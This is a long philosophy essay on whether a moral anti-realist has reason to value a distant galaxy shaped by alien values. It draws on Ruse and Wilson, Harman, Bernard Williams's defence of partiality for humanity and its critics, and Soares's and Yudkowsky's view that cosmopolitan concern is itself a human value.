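# How an anti-realist should value a universe shaped by alien values

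## What the question asks, and what anti-realism leaves open

Suppose an intelligent species has settled a distant galaxy and arranged it to suit itself. Its members live in ways no human would choose. Some of their largest projects make no sense to a human observer, but the aliens care about them a great deal, and by their own standards things have gone well. A person on Earth who will never meet them learns all this. Does that person have any reason to be glad about it?

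Someone who believes in objective morality can try to find out whether the galaxy contains things that are simply good. Someone who denies it has only human standards to judge by, since no standard stands above both species. The question is whether human standards could ever favour a way of life that developed without humans. The answer determines whether a universe in which humanity stays home and other civilizations settle the stars might still be rather good, or whether the stars that aliens reach first are worth no more than empty ones.

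### The kinds of anti-realism

Moral anti-realism is the view that no moral facts hold independently of what some being cares about or would care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses a diamond to illustrate this kind of dependence. The diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, but it is worth $1,000 only because people think so, and it would be worth less if everyone thought it was. For an anti-realist, moral facts (if there are any) are more like the diamond's price than its composition.

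Four positions come up repeatedly in this debate:

- Subjectivists hold that "better" means better by the values of the one judging, either as those values are now or as they would be after reflection.
- Relativists hold, in the definition given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, that moral judgments are true or false only relative to a standpoint, such as a culture's, and that no standpoint is uniquely privileged.
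- Expressivists hold that a moral judgment voices an attitude and does not report a fact. The philosopher A. J. Ayer thought that "Stealing money is wrong" amounts to saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone.
- Error theorists hold that moral judgments do try to report facts and always fail, because the world contains no such facts. They think of morality roughly as an atheist thinks of religion.

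Relativism isn't strictly a form of anti-realism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Someone could believe that different castes objectively have different duties. The kind of relativism that matters for aliens, which ties each standpoint to what some group cares about, is anti-realist. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on how likely the long-run future is to go well, mentions that academic philosophers often class subjectivism as a weak form of realism.

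The question about the galaxy still makes sense on all four positions. A subjectivist asks whether the settled galaxy is better than an empty one by their own values, and a relativist asks the same about the values of some group. An expressivist asks what attitude to take toward it. An error theorist will say that "the alien galaxy is morally good" is untrue, like every other claim of its type, but still prefers some futures to others and can ask which ones they prefer. So on an anti-realist view, a person's reasons to value the galaxy have to rest on what that person cares about, or would care about after reflection.

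Anti-realism does weaken one reason to trust alien values, though. Forethought suggests that readers who find the idea of moral realism confused can treat it as a prediction that beings from very different starting points, including aliens and AIs, would reach the same ethical views under the right conditions. A realist who expects this can hope that wise aliens will fill their galaxy with the right things, although the aliens might learn the moral truth and not be moved by it. For an anti-realist, the aliens' long and careful reasoning is poor evidence that a human would like the result, so the human has to look at what is actually in the galaxy.

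### A tempting argument and its mistake

From the denial of objective value, people sometimes slide to the conclusion that aliens can't matter to humans at all. Spelled out, the reasoning goes something like this:

1. Nothing has value except in relation to the attitudes of some valuing being.
2. So the standards by which a human judges an alien galaxy come from human minds.
3. Standards that come from human minds can favour only human things: human lives, human interests, or ways of life much like the human one.
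4. The alien galaxy contains no human things.
5. So a human has no reason to value the alien galaxy.

Anti-realists should accept premises 1 and 2, and premise 4 is true by the description of the case. Premise 3 is mistaken because it confuses the source of a value (the mind that supplies it) with its scope (whatever the value is about). A value can come from a human mind and be about something outside it, just as an astronomer's curiosity about a quasar comes from a human brain but is about the quasar.

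Environmental philosophers faced this problem earlier, because they wanted to say that nature matters for its own sake, but many of them doubted that value exists without valuers. *J. Baird Callicott on Value*, a blog post by KBJ (2008), quotes a 1980 passage in which Callicott argues that if people can value other people for their own sake, they can value land in the same way. KBJ adds that a subjectivist can accept this, because whether value depends on a valuing subject is a separate issue from whether someone values a thing for itself or for its uses. If people can value soil and rivers for their own sake, it is hard to see why they couldn't value aliens that way too, since aliens at least have lives that can go well or badly.

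Let V<sub>H</sub>(w) be how good a possible world w is by the standards of some human H. The subscript identifies the source of the values, while their scope depends on which features of w raise or lower V<sub>H</sub>(w). One person's V<sub>H</sub>(w) might be the total welfare of all the humans in w, and another's might be the total welfare of every being in w. Both functions belong to humans, but only the first leaves out nonhuman welfare. Premise 3 amounts to the claim that no human could have the second function, which anti-realism does not imply.

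The notation also helps to show why value that comes from human minds doesn't vanish from the universe when humans die out, which is a common worry, or at least not in any sense that bears on the question. H is judging now, and the world without humans is what H judges. Similarly, a parent can care today how a child's life will go after the parent's death. The diamond is a slightly misleading example here, since a price seems to need a market that exists alongside the stone, whereas caring about a distant galaxy requires nothing to be true there except the things one cares about.

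Minds enter the case in two places, which may be part of why the argument tempts people. The aliens in the galaxy enjoy and suffer, and a human mind supplies the standard by which their enjoyment and suffering count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that "mind-dependence" is tricky, because hardly anyone doubts that the moral status of an act depends partly on mental states such as the pain it causes. Anti-realism is a thesis about where the standard comes from, so it doesn't change how much the aliens suffer.

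The conclusion does follow if we replace premise 3 with the weaker claim that humans in fact care only about human things and would still do so after reflection. But this is a claim about human psychology, so anyone who uses it has to show that it's true, and some people at least appear to care about beings quite unlike themselves. Whether such cosmopolitan concern really belongs among human values is disputed.

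### Ruse and Wilson's repellent aliens

Evolutionary biology supplies some of the best material for the repaired argument. In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, the philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist E. O. Wilson (1986) argued that people think morally because they inherit "epigenetic rules", biases in mental development that make some things easier to learn than others. Because these rules come from a species' particular history, another intelligent species would probably start from different ethical premises. Ruse and Wilson imagine aliens who sincerely regard cannibalism, incest, parricide, the love of darkness and decay, and the eating of one another's faeces as highly moral. Humans would find all this repugnant, but if they had descended from different stock, they might do the same and feel sure that it was right. The paper concludes that "no abstract moral principles exist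 outside the particular nature of individual species."

If the conclusion is right, the alien code has no authority over humans and the human code has none over the aliens. But it doesn't follow that humans should be indifferent to how the aliens live. Someone who finds the aliens repugnant isn't indifferent and is already judging them by a human standard. Human values evidently do apply to alien lives, and the problem is that the judgment in this case is unfavorable. It also isn't obvious that humans would judge everything on the list the same way, since a love of darkness and decay has no evident victim, while parricide does unless the parents are willing.

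The repaired argument rests on Ruse and Wilson's account of where altruism comes from. Natural selection favoured helping close relatives, who share one's genes, and others who were likely to return the favour. Aliens in a distant galaxy are neither, so one might expect human concern not to extend nearly that far.

But another example in the same paper suggests caution about inferring a feeling's scope from its evolutionary origin. Mating between siblings produces less healthy children, and Ruse and Wilson attribute its near-universal avoidance to a sensitive period in childhood. Children who live in close contact before the age of about six are later unable to form strong sexual bonds with each other. This inhibition evolved because of siblings, but it also appears between unrelated children who grew up together in Israeli kibbutzim, and in Chinese households that raised a future bride alongside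 the son. Concern for others might similarly extend beyond the relationships that caused it to evolve. We can find out whether it does by looking at what people care about.

We also know less about how strange an alien morality would be than the list of horrors suggests. Ruse and Wilson deny there is evidence for moral premises that would suit any civilized species on any planet. Yet animals other than primates also help kin and trade favours, and the paper itself suggests that philosophers' emphasis on fairness grew out of trading favours. A social species elsewhere could easily have arrived at something similar. Ruse and Wilson proposed a "comparative ethics" to study the moral systems other intelligent species might evolve, but conceded that with only one species to examine, it is difficult to tell which parts of ethics can vary. We therefore have little reason to be confident that alien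 values would be either repellent or agreeable.

### Harman's beings from space

The philosopher Gilbert Harman used aliens for a different purpose in his 1975 paper "Moral Relativism Defended". He imagines intelligent beings who land on Earth with no concern for human life or happiness. If an act of theirs would injure a human, that gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman thinks it would be odd to say that these beings ought not to attack, or that it would be wrong of them. Humans would still resist, and would regard them as terrible enemies to repel or even destroy.

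Harman's explanation is that a judgment about what someone morally ought to do implies that the agent has reasons to do it and that the speaker endorses those reasons. He calls these "inner judgments" and writes them as a four-place relation, Ought(A, D, C, M). It means roughly that, given motivating attitudes M and considerations C, D is the course of action for agent A that the best reasons support. The beings from space lack the attitudes that humans share, so a human who tells them what they ought to do has nothing to appeal to.

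What matters most for the distant galaxy is the type of judgment that Harman leaves alone. Besides the "ought to do" that links an agent to an act, he recognises an "ought to be" that evaluates a situation. His example is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, brought up to feel only contempt for outsiders. On Harman's view it would be a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to kill his target. One can still say that it ought not to be the case that such people go around killing, meaning that it's a terrible thing. The same goes for aliens. A human can decline to tell them what they ought to do with their galaxy and still judge what they have made of it. (Harman credits Thomas Nagel with a wrinkle: "ought to be" often hints that somebody should have done something, which is why people don't say that a hurricane ought not to have killed fifty people just because the deaths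 were terrible. For a galaxy beyond human reach, plain "good" and "terrible" are the safer words.)

Critics have disputed the claim about "ought to do". Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, replies that telling the killer he ought not to kill is pointless, because he won't listen, but makes perfect sense. He argues that the killer would understand and accept "you ought to kill him", and that if a sentence is well formed, so is its denial. David Copp objects, as De Mondal reports in *A Critical Assessment of Gilbert Harman's Internalist Thesis of Moral Relativism*, that lacking the right attitude doesn't excuse anyone, since the lack may itself be a fault. Harman's claim also rests on an assumption that he states openly but does not defend in the paper, that reasons come from an agent's goals, desires and intentions, and rationality alone can't supply them. Some students balked at this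 assumption when he later put the case to them with invulnerable Martians who had "no reason whatsoever" to spare humans. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman describes the sort of student who thinks he means only that the Martians have no reason of self-interest, and who can't see how they could lack a moral one.

These objections seem fairly strong, especially Lomasky's, but they hardly affect how we should value the galaxy. If the critics are right, humans can say more about aliens than Harman allowed. The judgment of what the aliens bring about remains the same whether or not the critics are right.

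### Three things a human might value

"Is the galaxy good?" is still too coarse a question, because a human who looks at it with approval could be approving of any of three things:

- the welfare of individual aliens, meaning how well each life goes for the one who lives it;
- aliens getting what they want, whether or not this makes any life go better;
- alien values deciding how resources are used, so that the galaxy is an alien-shaped region, one whose matter and energy are arranged according to the values of an alien civilization.

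In the friendliest version of the case, the aliens get what they want, their values decide what happens, and the galaxy contains welfare. But each of these can be present without another. Suppose the aliens want above all to turn their galaxy into an enormous crystal lattice. They build machines to do it and die out, satisfied that the work will continue. The aliens get what they wanted and their values determine what becomes of the stars, but from then on the galaxy contains no welfare. Or suppose that human-built machines arrive first and give the aliens exactly what they would have chosen. The aliens get what they want, but their values don't decide what happens, since the machines' owners could have chosen otherwise. A species can also govern its galaxy by its own values but do it so badly that few of its members get what they want. And if the aliens keep pets, the pets have welfare but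 no influence over what happens to the galaxy.

People who agree that "aliens matter" may therefore disagree about almost every actual galaxy. Someone who cares only about welfare will see the lattice as a waste, and won't mind humans managing the aliens as long as the aliens are happy. Someone who thinks a species should decide the fate of its own region will object to human management however happy the aliens are. Ruse and Wilson's aliens might do well on all three counts. A person could be glad that they are happy, and even that they succeed, but still wish that different values had shaped the place.

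### Judging after reflection

An anti-realist still has to choose which human values to judge by. On the simplest subjectivism that Forethought describes, one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it. A person who is disgusted by the faeces-eating aliens and would prefer an empty galaxy is then right by their own standard, and there is nothing further to ask. More sophisticated versions appeal instead to what some idealised version of the person would prefer. This introduces reflective values, which are what a person or species would value after learning more and thinking longer, in ways they themselves endorse.

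Reflection could greatly change how humans value an alien civilization. Arbital's *Cosmopolitan value*, an encyclopedia-style entry for people who work on AI alignment, describes one that at first seems bizarre, with little that humans know how to value. According to the entry's conjecture, humans who really understood it and made some effort to widen their concern would come to see it as "a galaxy no less to be valued than our own". But the alignment theorists Arbital describes predict that if a machine devoted to making paperclips had filled the galaxy, full understanding would leave humans horrified. So reflection can lower an opinion as well as raise it, and how far it moves a given person may depend on how they choose to reflect.

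The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) for the combined reflective values of a whole group or species. "Coherent" reflects the assumption that the members' reflective values agree well enough to combine into one set. Humanity may have a CEV, and an alien species may have a quite different one. Aliens could therefore shape the galaxy according to either what they want now or what they would want after reflection. With a few more centuries of thought, the builders of the crystal lattice might have wished that they had built something else, or had stayed alive to enjoy it. A human who wants aliens to get what they want therefore has to decide whether their current or their reflective wants count.

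## The view that loyalty to humanity is reason enough

A person could learn everything about the alien galaxy, think about it for years, and still care most about humans. Their only reason might be that humans are their own kind. The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought this was a perfectly good reason, though many philosophers regard it as a bias that reflection ought to remove. His posthumous essay *The Human Prejudice* is probably the best defence of his view. Most of the essay is about animals, but the last part discusses aliens.

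Williams defends a parochial stance, one that gives special or exclusive weight to humans, human values or the human lineage because they are ours. He argues only for special weight, which is very different from exclusive weight.

### The missing cosmic viewpoint

Williams observes that most Renaissance writers assumed that humans have a definite importance in the scheme of things. Some celebrated human excellence. Luther saw humans as wretched and fallen, but thought that their fall mattered enormously to God. Bertrand Russell seems to have concluded from the vastness of the universe that human importance is tiny. Williams thinks Russell made the same mistake as the others, which was to assume that there is a cosmic point of view from which human importance can be measured. Williams thinks there is none, so human activities can matter or fail to matter only to humans or to other creatures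 with a point of view of their own.

This gives Williams a reply to people who say that anyone who puts humans first must secretly believe that humans are more important in absolute terms. Someone who puts humans first need only believe that humans are more important to us. Similarly, a woman who rescues her own son from the sea before other children doesn't have to think he is the most important child there.

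But the lack of a cosmic ranking isn't a reason to prefer humans. Teaching notes on the essay, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, point out that the critics don't need a cosmic viewpoint either, since a human who denies that humans matter more is also judging from a human point of view. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams but accepts something close to this. Grau thinks that if someone values sentience and rationality but not humanity as such, Williams can only reply that those values have no firmer foundation than his own. So anti-realism permits loyalty to humanity but doesn't require it.

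### The comparison with racism

Critics call favouring humans "speciesism". They say that "because she's human" is no better a reason to favour someone than "because he's white" is to give someone a job. Williams answers by looking at how people have used these reasons. Racists rarely offered race alone as a justification. At first they discriminated and felt no need to explain themselves. When they had to explain, they cited the supposed intellectual or moral weakness of the people they excluded. Those claims were at least relevant, but they were false and helped maintain the discrimination.

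By contrast, we treat "It's a human being" as reason enough to help. If we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we try to get them out without first asking about their intelligence. When people do look for supporting reasons, such as language or culture, these seem to add little. Insects are also a spectacular product of evolution, and it would be odd to defend insecticide by claiming that human flourishing is simply better than insect flourishing.

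Williams admits that the preference could still be a prejudice despite this difference. A critic can say that a bias nobody tries to justify is especially deep. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu, in a reply that Grau quotes, adds that the difference is an accident of history. Racists could have treated race as a basic reason and offered no rationalisations, and that would hardly have made them less racist. Grau responds that Williams was describing how these attitudes work in real life, and that a contingent fact about people can still be a deep one. This seems right as a reading of Williams, but it explains why species loyalty is hard to give up without showing that it isn't a prejudice.

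Williams gives another difference between racism and favoring humans over animals. Animals can't ask for a justification or understand one, so the only question about them is how humans should treat them. A white man who thinks that the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced. Intelligent aliens, unlike animals, could argue back, and Williams says that anyone who saw them merely as creatures for us to treat well or badly would have seriously underestimated the problem. The comparison with racism is therefore closer for aliens than for any animal on Earth, which makes it harder to use the essay to dismiss aliens.

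### The aliens who would manage us

Williams finds the usual science-fiction plots too easy. If aliens arrive to eat us, we fight, and it would be crazy to debate their rights. If they come to help, in ways we recognise as help, there isn't much of a problem either, so he then makes the case harder.

First he imagines benevolent aliens who are unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms. They just want to live quite closely with humans, and perhaps also to make the world what we would call more disgusting. Next he imagines aliens who are moderately good-looking, very reasonable, and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned from experience that too much species self-assertion or cultural autonomy is destructive, so they propose to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities.

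Williams expects humans to split into collaborators and resisters, with the resisters organising under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". He compares them to a group defending its ethnic or cultural identity, and thinks their slogan is a real ethical appeal. It draws on loyalty to one's species, a concept he thinks people already have and use all the time. They never have to state it, because no other species on Earth could make such an appeal on its own behalf.

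In the last version, the fair-minded and far-sighted aliens study human history and decide that human prejudices can't be reformed, and that things will never be better in this part of the universe until humans are gone. Williams says that wise aliens wouldn't have to think this, and that humans who believe in universal moral principles wouldn't have to agree. But those humans might agree, and if they were reluctant, they couldn't be sure that their reluctance wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. At that point, he thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

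The question has force because the two sides can't both win, so we learn little from it about aliens who leave humans alone. Williams says in passing that if humans and aliens proved too different to live together, the best they could do might be to agree not to attack each other and coexist at a distance. The species in the settled galaxy already live like that, and a resister who had driven the managers off Earth could still hope that the managers did well at home.

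### Do the replies need moral facts?

In the passage that Grau quotes, Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher whose views Williams was attacking, answers that we should reject the tribal instinct and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer finds it far-fetched that a well-informed and fair judge could ever see no alternative to removing humanity, but he would accept that verdict if it came.

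Taken literally, this answer assumes that one side is right regardless of what anyone cares about, and Singer believes that. In the Institute of Art and Ideas' *Mapping morality* (2022), he says he followed R. M. Hare's prescriptivism, which treats moral judgments as prescriptions, for many years. He gave it up because it seemed to leave an amoralist with no reason, apart from self-interest, not to punch people gratuitously. But Singer was attacking speciesism in the 1970s, well before he changed his mind, so that attack can hardly depend on moral realism. In an interview with Walker, *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, he also grants that things can matter to us without objective truths, because we may feel sympathy for others and hate that people somewhere are being tortured.

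An anti-realist can therefore rewrite Singer's answer as "I'm on the side of less misery and injustice, and I care about that more than I care about humans surviving." This preference is coherent, but it doesn't bind someone who wants something else, so it doesn't prove that Williams made a mistake. It does mean that his question has more than one honest answer.

Savulescu's reply starts from "personism", the view that what matters is having the capacities of a person, such as self-awareness and rationality, rather than membership of a particular species. This part doesn't need realism. The second part does, because it claims that we have a reason to value these capacities, just as the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we disapprove of it. Williams denied that there are reasons of this kind. On his account, someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation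 could lead them to it from motivations they already have, including their loyalties and projects. Savulescu objects that parents who didn't care about their children would then have no reason to. Grau answers that deliberation and imagination can bring people to care about new things. He also points out that realism wouldn't settle the dispute, because if some reasons hold whatever anyone wants, one of them might be a reason for humans to care about humanity.

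The other part is a claim about what people value, which is the sort of claim an anti-realist can use. Suppose we discovered that half of all humans were based on silicon instead of carbon. Savulescu expects that we wouldn't be very bothered, and infers that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that we would still regard the silicon people as human, because the everyday ethical concept of "human" isn't a genetic one.

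In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) give a more telling pair of cases, in which you have time to save only one of two occupants of a burning building. If one is a permanently unconscious human and the other is a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person, they think you must save the extraterrestrial. If the human is a person too, they think it's plausible that you may save the human. They report no survey to support these verdicts, but many readers will probably share them. Grau mentions that we don't eat our dead, which personism has trouble explaining. People seem to value both personhood and humanity, and the value they place on personhood extends to aliens.

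Savulescu has more trouble with Williams's final scenario, in which aliens try to kill a human for the sake of a better world. He thinks the human may resist out of self-interest, even if morality favours the aliens. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether a universal morality could justify resistance. The objection has less force for an anti-realist, who thinks that a person may care about self-interest, loyalty and the welfare of strangers, and that no higher authority determines which of these concerns counts as the moral one.

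One argument in Williams's essay would count directly against the settled galaxy if it worked. Utilitarians sometimes imagine an ideal observer who takes on the suffering of every creature equally. Williams says this would be an unendurable nightmare, and anyone who acted on it would annihilate the Earth and any other planet with similar suffering. Singer and Savulescu both reply that he has imagined an observer concerned only with suffering, and that one who also took in happiness needn't want to destroy anything. Grau doubts that the happiness would be much consolation. He compares this to Ivan Karamazov's question of whether you would create a happy world if it required torturing one small child to death. But Grau's point mainly shows that no sane person could be the observer. A human can consider alien lives a few at a time, and can decide whether their happiness makes up for their suffering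 by consulting their own values, without any moral facts.

### Three kinds of parochialism

"Loyalty to humanity" can mean partiality to human beings, attachment to human values wherever they are found, or attachment to the human lineage and its history. In ordinary life all three lead us to favour the same people, but they can have different implications for aliens and distant descendants.

The resisters have a **partiality to human beings**, which would also lead someone to save the human person from the fire. Pugh and colleagues base it on shared history, because only humans took part in developing the capacities that set humans apart from other animals. They think it gives only weak reasons, which apply once we have met our stricter duties to persons of any species. Williams would give it more weight, but on either view it affects how we should choose when humans and others compete for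 help or resources. Aliens who take nothing from us don't compete with anyone we favour, so our partiality gives us no reason to think less of their galaxy.

**Attachment to human values** can mean two things, because "human values", as Williams points out, has two senses. It can mean the values that humans have, which can be about anything, or it can mean values that express our humanity. Someone attached to values of the second kind might care above all about friendship, humour and music in roughly the forms that humans know. This person would prefer aliens who had invented jokes for themselves to human descendants who had given them up. They would judge the alien galaxy by what its inhabitants had made, regardless of whether those inhabitants were human. They may find little there to value if the aliens love only darkness and decay, like those in Ruse and Wilson's example.

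The clearest model for **attachment to the lineage** is the work of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, which Pugh and colleagues discuss. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something better. Pugh and colleagues give the example of the Great Pyramid, which we might refuse to demolish even to make room for a finer pyramid. They also describe a family that keeps a worn-out dining table because of what it has meant to them. Cohen thought humans are worth preserving for both sorts of reason, because they are valuable creatures and because they are us.

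Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, groups Cohen with Johann Frick, who argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake and that the fitting response is to sustain it. On this view, the case against extinction doesn't depend on adding up future happy lives. Sustaining humanity also takes more than the survival of the species. In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns quotes an example of Frick's in which each generation starts from scratch, not knowing that any earlier one existed. The species survives, but Frick thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost.

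Samuel Scheffler argues for a similar attachment from what it is to value something. Normally, he argues, part of valuing a thing is seeing reason to sustain it over time. People who value human science, music or traditions therefore have reason to want successors who will continue them. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler asks readers to imagine that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their own deaths. He expects that many of their projects would seem much less worth pursuing, even though they would live just as long. Yet Pugh and colleagues report that he is sceptical about partiality for humanity. The two positions are compatible, since someone can want humanity to continue without thinking that a human stranger has a better claim to rescue than an alien one.

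A person with this attachment would regard human extinction as a loss that no alien civilization could make good, however splendid. But it doesn't follow that the alien civilization is worthless. The pyramid example even supports some protection for aliens. If we have reason not to demolish a valuable thing to make room for a better one, we have a similar reason not to replace an existing alien civilization with a human one, provided we see some value in the alien one. The dining table example doesn't support such protection, but a family can love its own table without thinking the neighbours' table is worthless.

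Attachment to the lineage may conflict with other concerns even when no aliens are involved. Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the particular attachments and projects of its last few generations, while impartial reasons will probably eventually favour its extinction. Our descendants could then face a version of Williams's final question.

### From priority to exclusion

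A simple formula shows how far loyalty goes. Suppose that a loyal human H cares only about welfare, and gives human welfare k times as much weight as alien welfare:

V<sub>H</sub>(w) = k × (human welfare in w) + (alien welfare in w), where k is greater than 1.

If k is 1,000, H will save one human rather than 999 aliens with as much at stake. Suppose H then compares the settled galaxy with an empty one, and the aliens take nothing from humans. Human welfare is the same in both worlds, so they differ only in alien welfare. If the aliens' lives are good on the whole, H must rank the settled galaxy above the empty one, however large k is.

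We can make the loyalty stronger still. Suppose that for H no amount of alien welfare could outweigh the smallest loss to a human. Alien welfare would still break ties, and aliens who take nothing from us present a tie. To make their galaxy worthless, H has to give alien welfare no weight at all, and no degree of priority for humans has that result. (A large k does make the galaxy count for little beside anything human, which matters when a parochial evaluator adds up a whole universe.)

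Like the repaired argument against valuing aliens, the exclusive version therefore needs the extra premise that humans care only about human things, even after reflection. Loyalty to humanity doesn't establish this premise, because someone who cares about their own kind may also care about other things.

A recent argument about the far future leaves the same gap. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* (2025), Riedener looks for reasons to care less about people who will live many thousands of years from now. He finds that kinship, gratitude and friendship give us little reason to do so. Such ties can make us care more about some people than about strangers, but they don't make us care less about anyone than we do about strangers, whom we ought to care about considerably. To set aside the common ancestry of all humans, he imagines that half of humanity descends from perfectly human-like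 aliens who came here long ago, and he thinks we should still care considerably about them. The example counts against making lineage a condition of concern, but since these aliens differ from us only in ancestry, it doesn't show what we should think about aliens who are truly strange.

Riedener's own reason for caring less about far-future people does depend on their strangeness. They might sense magnetic fields and enjoy "schmusic", in which performers move magnets around the audience. He argues that acting for the sake of a value one doesn't appreciate is inauthentic, as when a Zen teacher praises a clarity of mind she has never felt. This is a better candidate than loyalty for the missing premise, and it should appeal to anti-realists, who already tie a person's reasons to what that person would care about.

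But Riedener's argument doesn't reduce the value of alien lives to zero either. He assumes that welfare consists at least partly of objective goods, such as friendship and achievement, and acknowledges that this limits his argument. A human who can't understand magnet music can still be glad that the audience is enjoying it. His principle also concerns how people should act, and we can be glad that the aliens exist without doing anything for them. An exclusive parochialist has to go further and say that we wouldn't care about alien happiness, even if we fully understood that it was happiness. Some people may be like that. If so, they lack a concern that others have, and they should also explain why their concern stops at their species and not at their nation, their family or themselves.

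Williams himself rejects the extra premise. He thinks humans have reasons to extend their sympathies to other animals, and he calls this "already a human disposition". He adds the qualification "so far as they are in our power", and the distant aliens are not. But this qualification limits only what we could do for them, and we can still wish them well.

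## The view that cosmopolitan concern is itself a human value

Williams thought that humans are disposed to extend their sympathies beyond their own species. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), make a stronger claim. They believe that humans, at least on reflection, care about strange minds for those minds' own sake. They regard this cosmopolitan stance as a human value in the sense that it exists in human brains and, for all we know, nowhere else.

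Soares would be delighted to meet aliens, and he thinks the galaxies they settle are probably better than empty ones. But he suspects that a future controlled by a random alien species would be orders of magnitude worse than one controlled by humans.

### A concern that doesn't depend on being returned

Soares separates narrow human desires, such as a taste for vanilla ice cream, from broad ones, such as the wish that everyone have ice cream they enjoy and that alien minds get the alien things they want. Soares argued in 2023 that the dream of a universe where all sorts of minds do well is a human one, even though it is about others: "it's written in our hearts; it's not written in the stars." On this view, the broad desires have no more authority than the taste for vanilla, and a sufficiently clever mind would not necessarily come to share them, as people sometimes assume it would.

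Soares's favourite illustration is a species of ant-people who would happily murder humans and lay eggs in the corpses, and who hold back only because humans are too well defended. So the two species trade. The humans grow fond of the ant-people anyway, and make cartoons in which ant-people discover the meaning of friendship. The ant-people find this absurd, since natural selection never gave them the feelings shown in the cartoons. Soares thinks the humans are not making a mistake, because their goodwill never depended on the ant-people returning it.

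The story of the ant-people shows that someone who wishes aliens well needn't first find out whether the aliens would do the same for them. It can't show that real aliens would lack this concern, because the ant-people are invented.

In his Arbital entry on cosmopolitan value, Yudkowsky describes it as what emerges when people step out of their local standpoint and try to adopt a broader one. His evidence that humans have this concern is that people have many times met strangers whose ways they found repugnant or confusing, and have later brought those strangers into their circle of concern and learned that they had good things of their own. A cosmopolitan, on his account, accepts in advance that this will happen again. Soares adds that the circle has widened as humans have grown in power and knowledge. He also takes people's excitement at science fiction about alien minds as a fallible clue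 to what they would favour after reflection.

Neither piece of evidence is very strong. All the strangers in the historical cases were human, with human bodies and emotions, so their ways were bound to contain something recognisable. An anti-realist also has to be careful about calling the change "moral progress", because the people who approve of it hold values it produced. They might approve just as warmly if human concern had narrowed instead. Still, the history does show that human concern can spread far beyond the people who first aroused it.

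This view does not settle how many alien species would share the concern. Soares traces the concern to accidents of human ancestry. In his account, our ancestors needed allies outside the family and were not intelligent enough to work out exactly what each favour was worth, and natural selection then had too little time to reduce their generosity. He tentatively guesses that many aliens would be grudging trade partners who would kill us if we were weaker, and that a smaller fraction would be friendly.

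Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks that reasoning from such accidents proves less than it seems to. By his count, Yudkowsky has listed about ten of them. Suppose that each of n independent accidents adds an amount of kindness with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Total kindness then has mean nμ and standard deviation σ√n, so its spread relative to its mean is σ/(μ√n). With ten accidents, the relative spread is about a third of what it would be with one. Other species will have had different accidents, but their total kindness should be similar, and humans are unlikely to be exceptionally kind. The argument works if the effects of the accidents simply add up, but it fails if kindness appears only when most of them occur together. We have only one species from which to judge which is true.

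### Why caring about aliens isn't averaging over them

Soares's cosmopolitan judges a world w by the human standard V<sub>H</sub>(w), but alien lives and alien wants are among the things that raise or lower that value. Soares rejects an alternative account of cosmopolitanism, which makes the standard less human by averaging it with those of other species. With one alien standard V<sub>A</sub>(w), the average would be ½V<sub>H</sub>(w) + ½V<sub>A</sub>(w), and more species would add more terms.

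Cosmopolitan concern differs from averaging everyone's preferences when aliens want something horrible. Soares imagines the Fuzzies, a small species that hasn't reached technological maturity and lives on a planet inside the territory of the ant-people, who are preparing to annihilate them. In an average, the ant-people's wish to be rid of the Fuzzies counts in favour of the extermination, and the Fuzzies' wish to live may not outweigh it. Soares's cosmopolitan cares about the welfare of both species and doesn't care any less about the Fuzzies to accommodate the ant-people. The cosmopolitan steps in to protect the Fuzzies, by trade if possible, because war is wasteful.

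Averaging over every possible value system is worse still. For any value function V, the opposite function, −V, ranks every pair of worlds the other way round. If the average gives both the same weight, they cancel, and every world gets the same score. Rob Bensinger, who helped Soares write up his views, says informally that someone who embraced differences in values as fully as possible would seem to have no preferences left.

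Soares's other case, the Blight, is a region of the universe that looks vaguely like life but clearly isn't sentient. He suggests keeping some of it in museums and cleaning up the rest. On his view, complexity wouldn't make it worth keeping. In one of his parables, an AI fills the universe with puppet shows that are all different but have no audience, and Soares expects readers to find this bleak. He likens such a universe to an art gallery that nobody visits.

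A cosmopolitanism that can condemn the Blight needs a positive account of what is valuable. The blogger Scott Alexander gives part of one in *Should The Future Be Human?*, which asks what would make AIs acceptable successors to humans. He would be more willing to accept them if they were clearly many distinct individuals, and if they had art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some of these would be useful for almost any goal, since even a paperclip maximizer has a use for physics, whereas music seems to be a by-product of how human brains happen to work. Such lists give cosmopolitanism some content, but as they get longer, they start to read like descriptions of humans.

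### Worse than human control, better than nothing

Soares has several reasons for ranking alien control below human control. He thinks "cosmopolitan value" includes many separate requirements for the future, though it sounds simple, and a species that evolved elsewhere is unlikely to aim at all of them (the "fragility of value" thesis). Aliens may also trample weaker species, as the ant-people do. He also suspects that many aliens have no feelings at all.

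To show that a powerful agent needn't be conscious, he describes a machine that produces a random sequence of actions and then resets time, repeating this until a chosen outcome occurs. If the outcome is a universe full of paperclips, the machine will end up in a future with well-defended factories and probes spreading between the stars, even though it never planned or felt anything. This shows only that steering the future without consciousness is possible in principle, not how often evolution produces agents that do it.

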